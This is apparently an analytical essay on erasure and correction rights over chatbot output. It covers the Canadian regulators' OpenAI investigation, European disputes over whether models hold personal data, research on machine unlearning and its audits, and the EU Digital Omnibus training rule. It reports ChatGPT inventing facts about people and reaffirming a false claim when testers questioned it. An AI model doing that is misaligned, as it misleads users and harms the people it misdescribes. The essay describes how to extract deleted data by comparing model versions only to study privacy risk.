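Canadian regulators have published the most detailed outside account of OpenAI's procedures. The federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early ChatGPT, and also considered changes OpenAI made afterwards. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises their findings, and a longer report gives the details.

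Both users and non-users can send a request through OpenAI's privacy portal or by email. The outcome then depends on whether OpenAI can link the information to the requester and no one else.

| Request | What OpenAI says it does | If it cannot make the link |
|---|---|---|
| See one's data in the training set | Searches for a specific identifier, such as an email address or phone number | Says only whether the name appears |
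| Correct a false answer | Checks that the model produces it, weighs the case, then tries to correct it or blocks it | Nothing |
| Delete data from a model | Blocks the data in answers and filters them out of future training | Nothing |

A person with a rare name and a well-documented life will probably pass this test, but someone called David Mayer may not, even if he loses a job over the false story. OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, because releasing or blocking information based on a weak match could harm another person. But it gave the regulators no figures on how many requesters it matches, so outsiders cannot tell whether the last column of the table describes a few requesters or most of them.

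When someone asks OpenAI to correct what ChatGPT says about them, the company may first try to retrain the model slightly on the disputed point, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. If that fails, OpenAI adds the person's details to a blocklist and checks users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers against it. The regulators accepted that blocking may be the only workable substitute for correction, since OpenAI can hardly guarantee that a falsehood will never return.

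OpenAI has since added two measures. One makes ChatGPT more likely to search the web when a prompt concerns someone who has asked for a correction, so that the answer draws on current pages. The other blocks a single detail about a public figure and leaves the rest of the answer intact. The complainant of 2024 needed this second measure, but OpenAI told him then that it could block either everything about him or nothing. OpenAI described the measure to the regulators as a tool for public figures, although a private person with a common name would find it at least as useful.

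The regulators also asked how accurate ChatGPT was about people. OpenAI had never measured this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On a later test of questions about individuals, its models answered correctly 41% of the time on average without web access, ranging from 15.5% to 70%. The questions were designed to provoke invented answers, so everyday accuracy may have been better. GPT-5 did much better on a different test, in which it wrote short biographies: its error rate was 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. But such tests only work for people with enough published facts to check, and OpenAI described the subjects as notable figures. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a private Norwegian whom hardly anyone has written about.

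Under Canadian law, information need only be as accurate as its purpose requires. The regulators observed that a wedding speech requires less accuracy than a decision on a housing application. This standard is sensible but hard for a general chatbot to meet, because OpenAI cannot know whether the person asking about the woman with the theft conviction is her landlord or someone writing a speech for her wedding. During the tests, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and then confirmed the claim when the testers questioned it.

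The four authorities disagreed about the outcome. The federal commissioner considers the whole complaint resolved, provided OpenAI keeps its promises. Quebec agrees on individual rights, but not on consent or on how long OpenAI keeps data. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had built its models on scraped data without consent and could not obtain that consent under their laws, so improving the request form would not make the models lawful there.

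OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly reports on its commitments, but these are not public counts of requests, refusals or blocked names. Google publishes such totals for search. Pressure for figures may soon grow. Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026) reports that the EU has classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine and demanded compliance with stricter rules by the end of November. EU law requires services in that class to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, but it is not yet clear whether OpenAI's will cover privacy removals.

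### Falsehoods, old facts and private details

Requests to chatbot companies need different evidence and remedies depending on the complaint, though people often describe them all as wishes to be forgotten. Holmen objected only to false information about him. The woman with the theft conviction wants ChatGPT to stop repeating something true. Someone whose phone number appears in an answer may object to its disclosure even if the number is correct and recent.

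| Request | Example | What should decide it | What a good answer would contain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a falsehood | Holmen's invented murders | Whether the claim is true | The truth, or a plain statement that no information is available |
| Remove a true but old fact | The woman's theft | Its age and seriousness, her conduct since, and any remaining public interest | Nothing about the theft |
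| Remove private data | A home address or phone number | Whether anyone has a good reason to learn it from a chatbot | Nothing about that detail |

The public interest carries little weight in Holmen's case, because nobody benefits from believing the false claim that he killed his sons. In *TU and RE*, the Court of Justice ruled that freedom of expression does not count against a person's request to a search engine when the information is manifestly inaccurate. It would be odd to give a claim that ChatGPT invented more protection than one that someone published. In the theft case, by contrast, the requester admits the theft and disputes only whether others still need to know about it. A historian or journalist has a legitimate objection to removing that information, but almost none in Holmen's case.

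OpenAI's web-search measure, a remedy for invented facts, can make the problem of old ones worse. A search for Holmen before 2025 would presumably have found no murder, so the measure would have helped him. A search for the woman may find the old newspaper report of her theft, and the answer will then repeat it with a link. The Canadian testers found that GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 did without it. This is unsurprising, although the models also differed in other ways.

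Filters, too, catch phone numbers more easily than false stories. A phone number can be written in only a few ways, and a program can catch nearly all of them. A false murder story has no fixed wording, so to block it reliably, a filter has to interpret what a sentence means or suppress the person's name, with the results that Hood and Turley saw.

All three kinds of requester must also give the company information to get relief. To correct a wrong birthday, the public figure has to supply his real one, which he may not want ChatGPT to repeat either. The woman has to tell OpenAI about the theft. A company should keep such evidence separate from its training data and delete it once the evidence is no longer needed to operate the block.

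Some requests could be treated as either corrections or removals. If ChatGPT tells a landlord that the woman "has a criminal record", she can call that false, because a court has expunged it. But an accurate correction would mention the theft, which would be worse for her than saying nothing about it. She should ask for removal and offer the court order as a reason. A form that made people choose between correction and removal, and explained the consequences, would help her avoid asking for the wrong one. It would also make any published figures more informative, since approval rates can differ widely between kinds of request, as Google's do.

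### Is there anything in the model to erase?

noyb asked for a change to the model itself. Whether a person has a right to that depends partly on whether the model contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about it.

Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that the model's parameters capture relationships between fragments of words, and that these fragments carry no information about an identifiable person. It concluded that people can still use their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but cannot demand access to the model itself or have it corrected or erased.

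In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, in its Opinion 28/2024, rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. Graßhoff and colleagues quote its warning that personal data "may still remain 'absorbed' in the parameters of the model" even when the developer never meant the model to produce them. A developer can call a model anonymous only if evidence about that model shows an insignificant chance that someone could extract a person's data from it or obtain them through prompts.

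The Board's position fits the technical evidence better, since language models do memorise some of their training text. A fact about the woman can be recoverable even though, as Hamburg correctly says, no row in the parameters belongs to her. The disagreement matters most for downloadable models. If the parameters contain personal data, everyone who hosts a copy may have duties to the people that data describes; otherwise, those duties begin only when someone runs the model and gets an answer.

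The dispute matters less for Holmen than it seems. No newspaper had carried the murder story, and the model may have held nothing about it before generating it. He can complain about the output even under Hamburg's approach. The woman has more to lose from that approach, because real pages in the training data described her theft and she wants the model to permanently forget her connection to it.

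Even if she won the argument in principle, she would still have the problem of finding her data. CNIL generally accepts a company's reply that it cannot identify a particular person within its model, except in the rare cases where the parameters encode the data explicitly.

Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading would let companies easily avoid nearly every request. They also acknowledge that the GDPR does not require a company to gather extra information just to identify someone, and that probing a model for one person's data can expose other people's. A company that did not train the model may lack the training data that many of these tests rely on. A fair compromise would be to reject the excuse whenever the requester has a prompt that repeatedly produces the information, because the company then needs to identify only that output.

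The last dispute is over cost, which CNIL accepts as a possible reason to refuse retraining. The legal scholars Juliussen and colleagues, whom Graßhoff and colleagues cite for the opposite view, argue that full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee, so a person entitled to erasure can demand it. They take the right seriously, but their position would let one person's request trigger the most expensive operation an AI company performs, perhaps to remove a fact that a filter already keeps out of the model's answers. EU governments are discussing a leaked proposal on AI and data protection that noyb's *EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of Europeans* (2026) attacks for putting AI companies' profits ahead of individual rights.

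Companies that run their own chatbots replace their models anyway. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and told the Canadian regulators that it had not built its current models on either. It also said it now masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in web data before training, although it keeps the unfiltered originals. A binding promise to train the next model without the pages about her theft may therefore help the woman more than a right to have the present one rebuilt. CNIL treats output filters as a last resort when other measures would be disproportionate, which could justify a block that lasts until the next model. A permanent blocklist is harder to justify unless OpenAI can show that it tried to keep the data out of the new model and failed.

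## Experiments on removing data from language models and checking the result

Suppose a regulator sides with the woman convicted of theft and orders a chatbot company to make its model forget the conviction and certify that it has. A court clerk could check a few files and certify that a record had been cleared. The company would have to find out what its model associates with her, choose a way to remove it, and find a test that can show whether the removal worked. Researchers have studied each of these steps, though mostly with small models and invented people.

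*Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting between academic researchers and data-protection regulators. The researchers agreed that developers did not yet routinely use exact or approximate unlearning and mostly relied on filters.

### Finding what a model associates with a person

Most unlearning methods start from a "forget set", a list of the texts or facts to remove, which somebody has to compile. Searching the training data for the woman's name will find some of the pages. But as Gray and Smith point out, people write the same address in many different ways, and some facts appear on no single page. If one text mentions that Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday and another that John's house is in Washington, a model can infer that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday. A search for texts containing both "Lucy" and "Washington" would find neither.

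Testers can also question the model directly. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a collection of more than 5,000 sentence templates for doing this. The templates express 243 kinds of facts about people, taken from the public database Wikidata.

Staufer's test starts with a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", swaps Paris for 100 other birthplaces, and measures the probability the model assigns to each version. Paris might score highest simply because many people are born there, so the test counts only how much more probable the sentence becomes when her name replaces "This person". It then subtracts the average gain for similar-looking names, because the look of a name can help a model predict the birthplace. If Paris still ranks first, Staufer concludes that the model has linked it to her.

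Staufer ran the test on 15 models, from 410 million to 70 billion parameters, using facts about 200 people, half of them well known and half less so. The facts covered occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship, and each was worded eleven ways. Under the strict count, the true answer had to rank first for all eleven wordings.

| Model | Facts found, well-known people | Facts found, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no facts found |
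|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

The largest Mistral model did worst, possibly because its developer had filtered the training data more heavily. The way successes are counted affects the result even more than the choice of model. If one successful wording is enough, the LLaMA model got more than 80% of the facts about well-known people right. Staufer suggests that this lenient count may be closer to the GDPR's test, which is based on the means people are reasonably likely to use. That seems right for the woman, since a landlord needs only one question to work. The lenient count includes some lucky guesses, but a random choice among 101 answers is right only about 1% of the time, so eleven wordings could add at most about 11%.

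These rates are probably higher than they would be for private individuals, because even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, which the woman presumably doesn't. WikiMem has a template for criminal convictions, but the experiment didn't use it. Still, a company could run the same test on its own model with her name, the theft and 100 other offences. It could then certify that theft did not rank first in any of the eleven wordings. This claim is narrow, but an auditor could check it by repeating the test.

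### Retraining one shard at a time

Exact unlearning avoids much of this testing because it guarantees that the deleted pages had no influence on the model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes the best-known way to do this with less computation than full retraining. The developer splits the training data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. When someone asks for a page to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

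The retraining saved by sharding shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Suppose each request affects one of S shards at random. A given shard is unaffected by k requests with probability (1 − 1/S)^k, so the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k. With 20 shards, that is 5% for one request, 64% for 20 requests and 95% for 60.

If the company retrained after every request, 60 requests would take 60 times 5% of the compute for a full training run, or three full runs. Handling all 60 together would take 95% of one run. Batching saves about two-thirds of the work, but by then the shards save only 5% compared with ordinary retraining. Shards are most useful when requests are rare, or when a few are too urgent to wait for the next batch.

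A popular chatbot would probably get far too many deletion requests for sharding to help. At the rate of Google's delisting requests in 2024, nearly 15,000 a month, a monthly batch would affect practically every shard even if there were 1,000 of them. More shards also mean each model learns from less data.

Assuming that a request affects only one shard is also optimistic. If a dozen pages mention the woman's theft and the developer has scattered them at random among 20 shards, her request would require retraining on 46% of the shards on average. The developer could put all the pages about a person in the same shard, but it would have to know before training which pages concern whom, and many pages name several people.

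Lizzo and Heck think the method is rarely practical for large language models because it needs a special training process and much more storage. The original speed gains came from experiments on image classification and tabular data.

Periodic retraining without shards is simpler, but it depends on the company training new models from scratch. One expert at the meeting that Gray and Smith describe expected developers to do this less often as their model families mature, and to update an existing model instead. If the next model starts from the old one's parameters, a promise that the theft will be gone from it is worth little, so a regulator should ask whether the company will train that model from scratch.

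### Replaying the training run

Another exact method uses a single model and a detailed log of its training. In *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), the training software records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment, and periodically saves a copy of the model. To delete records, the operator returns to the last copy saved before the model was trained on any of them. The software then repeats the rest of the training with blanks in place of the deleted records.

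The repeated runs matched separate reference runs bit for bit in models of 160 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. In the largest test, Abdullah X deleted 1,013 of 20,256 records, and all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model matched those in the reference run. The log took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one saved copy of the model and its training state.

The method is exact but usually takes a lot of computation. If m deleted records lie at random points in the training run, the earliest comes on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through. The operator has to repeat everything after that point, on average about m/(m + 1) of the training, even with a copy of the model saved just before that record.

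| Records to delete, scattered at random | Retraining with 20 shards | Replaying the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 60 | 95% | 98% |

In the test with 1,013 deletions, the replay took 3,136 seconds, hardly less than the original 3,183. Replay saves more work when the deleted records come late in training. When Abdullah X deleted a group near the end of a run, he had to repeat only 41% of the steps. A developer could use this by training on pages about private people last, though it would again have to identify them in advance.

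Abdullah X took models that other developers had already trained and logged only some additional training, on a single graphics processor. If the web pages used in the original training mentioned the woman's theft, replaying the additional training would not remove it from the model. A developer would have to log the main training run from the start, across thousands of processors.

Where a log exists, it supports the strongest certificate of any method here. An auditor with the log, the saved copy and the remaining data could repeat the run and check that the result is identical. A match would prove that the company followed the procedure, but not that every backup copy of the deleted page is gone. The log also still contains an identifier for each deleted record, which the company should make meaningless to outsiders.

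An exact deletion may also change a model's answers very little. In one of the tests, Abdullah X trained a model on TOFU, a collection of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, and then deleted 400 of the pairs. The model's scores on those 400 barely changed. The model may never have learned them well, since the training was light and Abdullah X had not measured what it knew beforehand. Still, someone who saw only its answers would have had trouble telling that anything had been deleted.

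### Pushing a fact out of a finished model

The simplest approximate method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable. If the model gives "theft" a probability of 40% after the woman's name, each step lowers that probability a little. But the method has no natural stopping point, and the parameters it changes also encode other facts, so it can ruin the model.

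A gentler method, negative preference optimisation, treats the unwanted answer as one that a user has rejected. It lowers the probability that the model gives that answer, and pushes less hard the further that probability has fallen below the original model's. At the same time, developers usually train the model on material it should keep.

Researchers often test these methods on the TOFU dataset because its authors are invented, so a model can't have learned about them elsewhere. They train a model on all 200 authors, use the method to try to remove what it learned about 20 of them, and ask questions about both groups. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) scores the answers by looking for words that the correct answer adds to the question. For a question about what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, those words are mainly "historical fiction". The forget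 score is the share of such words missing from answers about the 20 authors, and the retain score is the share present in answers about the others.

On a model with 8 billion parameters, negative preference optimisation scored 0.87 for forgetting and 0.60 for retention, while gradient ascent scored 0.75 and 0.28. On a model with 1 billion parameters, gradient ascent scored a perfect 1.00 for forgetting but 0.00 for retention, because it had erased the model's knowledge of everyone. A company that reported only the forgetting score could present a broken model as a complete success.

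The forget score can also reward false answers. A model that says Montenegro writes cookery books gets full marks because its answer contains neither "historical" nor "fiction". If Montenegro were a real person, that answer would be a new falsehood of the kind Holmen complained about. A test for a privacy regulator should count invented answers separately from statements that no information is available.

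### Tests that disagree with one another

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that common tests can make unlearning look better or worse than it is. Some tests meant to measure what a model has kept also add information to it.

In one experiment, researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, then trained a model released before TOFU existed on up to 500 of them. The model then did significantly better on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. Because the authors are unrelated, it had presumably learned a pattern in how the questions and answers were written. Some tests alter a model before questioning it, and a better score afterwards may come from such a pattern rather than from memory.

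Tests that add text to the prompt have a similar problem. In one published test, the added text could carry about 1,500 bits of information. Encoding the answers the model then got right would take about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle have supplied them. To check whether this can happen, Feng and colleagues prepared similar text for a model that had not been put through unlearning. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

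Test results also depend on whether the model chooses an answer or writes one. In another stress test, a treated model picked the right letter for 53.9% of multiple-choice questions but gave the right answer in its own words for only 26.3%. A critic could cite the first figure to argue that the removal failed, and a company could cite the second to argue that it worked. People usually ask chatbots open questions, so the second figure is closer to what a landlord would see, though a letting agency's software might well use fixed options.

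Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information a test adds, and report results for several answer formats. They also suggest using tests of memorisation as a minimum standard. If a model still reproduces a text that it should have forgotten, unlearning has failed, but if it doesn't, unlearning may still have failed. Their experiments cover only a few methods and academic test sets, so they show that the flaws exist but not how many published results are wrong.

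Information that a method appears to have removed can resurface. A certificate should therefore give the date and version of the model tested, and the company should repeat the test after each update.

### Removing data and suppressing answers

Even with better tests, the regulator would still have to decide what the company must prove. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that are often conflated under the word "unlearning". Removal means that certain data no longer influence the model's parameters, while suppression means that certain information no longer appears in its answers.

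Suppressing an answer with a filter does not remove whatever the model learned from the page about the theft. If the woman's complaint is that the company had no right to train on that page, blocking the answer does not address it. A different prompt may also get past the filter.

Removing data from a training set does not guarantee that a model will stop producing it, because models generalise. A developer can delete every page containing someone's phone number and retrain, and the new model may still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also describe an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had shared personal photographs that included him. Similarly, a developer might remove a newspaper report of a theft but miss a forum thread that discusses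 it.

*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) draws on the ethics of human forgetting. It distinguishes between systems that never knew something or have completely forgotten it, systems that have forgotten it imperfectly, and systems that know it but do not act on it. People who ask for removal may want any of these. A woman with a theft on her record may be satisfied if landlords stop seeing it, whatever remains in the model's parameters. Someone whose medical file ended up in the training data may reasonably want the information removed from the parameters too.

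An order to "forget" should therefore specify the aim, and the certificate should address removal and suppression separately. For removal, the company would list the pages it excluded and the model it trained without them. For suppression, it would describe its test questions and report how often the information still appeared. Bogen and colleagues expect courts would judge suppression by whether the company made a reasonable effort, since no filter is perfect.

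Both statements could be true of the model while the chatbot still reveals the theft. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that information can also be stored in search indexes, temporary caches, an assistant's long-term memory and the records of connected tools. If a letting agent's assistant saved a note about the theft in March, retraining the model in June won't delete the note. They recommend that the company list every component the request covers, including those it can't inspect. The claim of removal is unsupported for any component that nobody has checked, even if a supplier says it has deleted its copy.

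### An audit only the provider can run

Tiwary and colleagues argue that evidence of deletion should be a separate requirement. They tested eleven approximate methods on TOFU against four criteria, and none met all four.

| Criterion | What it asks | Methods that fully met it, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Are the removed facts gone from the answers? | 7 |
| Retention | Does the model still know everything else? | 1 |
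| Leakage | Can an outsider avoid noticing which people the model forgot? | 4 |
| Auditability | Can the provider show that it treated the requested data differently? | 8 |

The audit compares the original model with the unlearned one by measuring how much less probable each text has become. Suppose the original model gave the words in a sentence about the theft an average probability of 50%, and the unlearned model gives them 0.5%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two, which is 100, so the gap is 4.6. If both models give a sentence about somebody else 50%, its gap is zero. If requested texts consistently have larger gaps than retained ones, the provider can show that its method affected the requested texts in particular. The audit score is the probability that a randomly chosen requested text has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 1 means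 that every requested text has a larger gap than every retained one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Three methods failed this test, so Tiwary and colleagues added a training step that directly enlarges the gap. The target gap is 6, at which the unlearned model assigns a text requested for removal a per-word probability about 400 times lower than the original model did. The step leaves the probabilities of retained texts roughly unchanged.

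The larger gap makes it easier for outsiders to notice the removal, so a second step hides it. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts an answer, and the system measures the gap for that draft. A large gap suggests that the draft contains removed information, so the system rejects it and has the original model write another draft without the words that led to the rejection. After three failed redrafts, the system sends the draft with the smallest gap.

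With both steps, the 8-billion-parameter model's average scores on TOFU rose to between 0.93 and nearly 1.00 on all four criteria. On a collection of news articles, however, average retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38, because the articles to forget and the articles to keep shared names, topics and phrases, and the system rejected many legitimate answers. That result should worry historians and journalists, since most disputes about old convictions arise over news.

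The audit proves less than its name suggests. The original model still writes every draft and retains everything it learned about the woman. The unlearned model is used only as a detector, so the system is an elaborate output filter. If she wanted the company to stop using a model trained on her data, it hasn't done so. The extra training also targets the same score that the audit reports, so a high score partly reflects training for the test.

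The person who requested the deletion can't check the score either, because only the provider has both models. To run the comparison, the provider also has to keep the original model and the text she wanted deleted. An independent auditor could repeat the calculation inside the company and confirm which model answers users. Without such an audit, the score is the company's unverified claim, though a more precise one than OpenAI's current assurances.

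The method is unsuitable for models that anyone can download, because someone with access to the parameters could use the enlarged gap to recover the data that people had asked to delete. Tiwary and colleagues warn that this privacy risk is severe, and they assume that the company keeps both models secret.

### How a removal can expose the person who asked

Even a perfect deletion can draw attention to the person who requested it. Someone with copies of the model from before and after the woman's request can notice that it used to connect her name to a theft and no longer does, much as Xue and colleagues could work out which links Google had delisted. A derived model that keeps the old information can also be used as the earlier copy.

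In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu and Pang (2025) found that exact unlearning, which retrains a model without the removed data, does not prevent extraction of that data. With access to the models from before and after retraining, they used the differences between them to extract some of the removed data, including from a simulated set of medical diagnoses. Retraining does not protect someone whose data is still in the old model, and the new model can help an observer find that data.

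Besides reducing cost, batching removal requests probably makes it harder to link a changed answer to one person's request, since a new version may omit the data of several thousand people and also differ in many other ways. Comparing versions is easy when a company releases a new one after each request, especially if it publishes the date of every removal.

A single version of a model can also reveal whom it was made to forget, if it responds oddly to questions about them. The leakage test in Tiwary and colleagues' study compares answers about forgotten authors with answers about newly invented ones who were not in the model's training data. One method had trained the model to say it didn't know. A simple check for refusals then scored the forgotten author higher in 88% of pairs, because the model refused to answer only about forgotten authors and made up answers about the new ones. The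 hiding step reduced such differences, but an observer could still tell the two groups apart about 61% to 65% of the time in comparable pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

To protect people who complain, a model would have to answer "I don't know" just as readily when asked about anyone else it has no information on. That would also have prevented the false claims about Holmen.

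## Europe's audit of erasure requests and its proposed rule on AI training

A company that could remove the theft from its model perfectly would still have to recognise the woman's letter as an erasure request, decide whether the law supports it and normally answer within a month. In 2025, data-protection authorities across Europe checked how organisations of all kinds handle such requests. EU governments have since agreed on a change to the GDPR that would strengthen the legal basis for AI training and so affect which requests succeed.

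### Who answered the questionnaire

The EDPB chose erasure for its 2025 joint audit because people use the right often and often complain about the results. Its register of final decisions in cross-border cases lists over 500 on erasure, more than on any other subject. Erasure accounts for about 19% of all complaints to the data protection authority in the Netherlands and in Luxembourg, but only about 5% in Spain.

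The thirty-two authorities that took part drew up a common questionnaire, but each decided whom to send it to, and some dropped or reworded questions. Denmark's authority wrote to online casinos, Estonia's and Greece's to retailers with loyalty programmes, and Austria's to public bodies. Nineteen authorities picked organisations whose activities affect more than a million people.

Together the authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 answers. Those that ran formal investigations received answers from every organisation they contacted. Most of the others had response rates of at least 60%, but four of those that contacted the most organisations had rates between 0.6% and 14%. The EDPB's possible explanations include summer holidays, outdated addresses and fear of an investigation. An organisation that ignores erasure requests is probably more likely to ignore a voluntary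 questionnaire about them, so the answers may make compliance look better than it is. Only some authorities asked for internal documents to check the answers against, so many answers were just the organisations' own descriptions of what they do.

Public bodies sent 431 of the 764 answers, and about half of those 431 came from local authorities. The audit is therefore better evidence of how local authorities handle erasure requests than of how technology companies do. The EDPB's breakdown by sector has no category for AI developers, and none of the seven problems it identified concerns trained models.

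### Few requests and many refusals

Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Customers seemed more willing to ask than employees, job applicants or people dealing with public services. Seven authorities noticed that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made a disproportionately large share of requests. This differs partly from the pattern in Michigan, where few eligible people applied, although a guardian may be the kind of helper that most people lack.

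Organisations tended to refuse either hardly any requests or more than half. Authorities that carried out formal investigations found most refusals justified, and the EDPB suggests that frequent refusers hold data covered by one of the legal exceptions. But it also warns that extremely high refusal rates may point to unreliable decisions. Each explanation could be right for some organisations, but the formal investigations covered only three to nine organisations each, too few to tell. Some of the pattern may also come from organisations that receive few requests, since one that gets a single request and refuses it has a refusal rate of 100%. Some organisations could not tell the authorities how many requests they had refused.

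Almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it "high". Each authority judged a different set of organisations, so the ratings give only a rough impression. The seven recurring problems are more informative.

| Problem | Authorities that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No proper internal procedure | 17 | One organisation assumed that emails were exempt |
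| Too little staff training | No count given | Staff do not recognise a request when it arrives |
| Poor information for the public | 13 | Refusals come without reasons |
| Misused exceptions | More than a dozen | Staff apply an exception without looking at the case |
| Unclear retention periods | A few | One organisation applied its longest period to everything |
| Data left in backups | Half | Data stay until a newer backup overwrites them |
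| Weak anonymisation | Several | Organisations mask part of a record and call it erased |

### Exceptions, backups and masked names

Some online newspapers cited freedom of expression when refusing to remove names and photographs, but had no record of weighing it against the person's privacy. They may well have been right to keep the stories. Without a record, though, neither the person nor a regulator can tell whether anyone considered the case. Editors have had a list of criteria for weighing the two since *Hurbain*.

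Other organisations refused because of their own "legitimate interest", again without weighing it properly. Legitimate interest is a legal basis for using data, not one of the five exceptions to erasure. The EDPB also notes that an organisation can stop using disputed data while it considers the request. A chatbot company could do much the same by filtering the disputed answer until it decides.

Organisations keep backups to recover from accidents and attacks, and editing a backup can make it less reliable. The EDPB accepts that deleting one person's data from a backup may not always be wise. In that case, the organisation should record erasure requests and carry them out again if it restores the backup. Many organisations had no such procedure and excluded backups from erasure by default. Some replaced the data with random characters, which preserves the structure of the file.

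AI companies keep similar copies. If a developer finds a fault in its newest model and goes back to the previous one, information that the update removed, such as a mention of someone's theft, will return unless the developer reapplies the removal. OpenAI's unfiltered originals of its web data could also bring the information back if a later training run started from them.

Organisations often anonymise data instead of deleting them to keep their statistics. This is legitimate if nobody can identify the person afterwards, but some had only masked part of the record or replaced the name with a code. If a shop changes the woman's name to "customer 4711" but keeps her date of birth, her postcode and the date of the theft, someone who knows her could still recognise her. Some medium-sized organisations used stronger methods than some large ones.

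The penalties have been modest. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests, and a Finnish parking company was ultimately fined €70,000, partly for keeping data too long. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But many complaints fail because the organisation is entitled to keep the data, as one authority found in most of its cases.

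### A legal basis for training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to a note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, the body that represents national governments, a new Article 88c of the GDPR would cover the use of personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest.

Many companies already rely on that basis when they collect web pages for training. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft on which the board invited comments in July, they must meet three conditions. The company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the company must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Filtering out certain kinds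 of data or certain websites can help a company meet the third condition.

The governments' position changed several times. In April 2026 they opposed the new article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the idea had been dropped. Their position was stricter than that of the data-protection authorities, which had supported the article in February on the condition that it included safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). By 21 May the idea was back in a draft seen by Tar and Newman, as described in their *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026). AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time in June. The Council agreed on its position on 21 October.

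*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the resulting rule, now numbered Article 88bis. It allows companies to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, to develop and operate an AI system or model. The right to object and a duty to take protective measures apply to all such processing, whatever its legal basis.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Their votes are weak evidence that they opposed the AI article, because Germany's reported complaints were mainly about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

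### Clarification or expropriation

The Council presents the package as a way to make the rules simpler and cheaper to follow. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who expects it to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Governments describe the AI provisions as clarifications of the legal basis. That description has some merit, since developers have trained on personal data for years without knowing whether a court would accept their justification. Certainty could even help people who want to object, because a company that relies on legitimate interest cannot deny their right to do so.

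In noyb's *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls the text a "digital expropriation". noyb reads it as making nearly any use of personal data lawful in the context of AI, including the use of old chats and social media posts, and of data about people who were never a company's customers. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data and have the money to use it. Teachers' unions had objected to a leaked draft a month earlier. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) warned that the draft would let technology companies exploit the data of students and educators.

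noyb thinks the article presumes that the company's interest prevails. Cornelißen thinks regulators must still weigh that interest against the person's, because the article refers to a GDPR provision that contains the balancing test. Cornelißen's reading seems better. Still, noyb is right to expect the article to have some effect on the balancing, since a regulator may hesitate to find against a practice that the law explicitly mentions.

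noyb also argues that the reference to the right to object adds nothing, because the right exists already. For training based on legitimate interest, this is correct. But the present right mostly covers data that an organisation uses for a legitimate interest or a public task. If the Council's text extends it to AI processing on every legal basis, people could also object when, for instance, a company says that it needs their data to fulfil a contract.

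### How the change would affect erasure

Suppose the woman asks an AI developer to erase the pages about her theft from its training data, and the developer refuses. Under the present law, she can argue that the developer had no right to train on them. The developer will claim a legitimate interest, and a regulator will check that claim against the three conditions. If the claim fails any of them, the processing was unlawful and the developer must erase the pages. She doesn't have to show that her situation is unusual. The finding may also help people who never complained, for example if the claim failed because the developer had made no effort to filter out private individuals' data.

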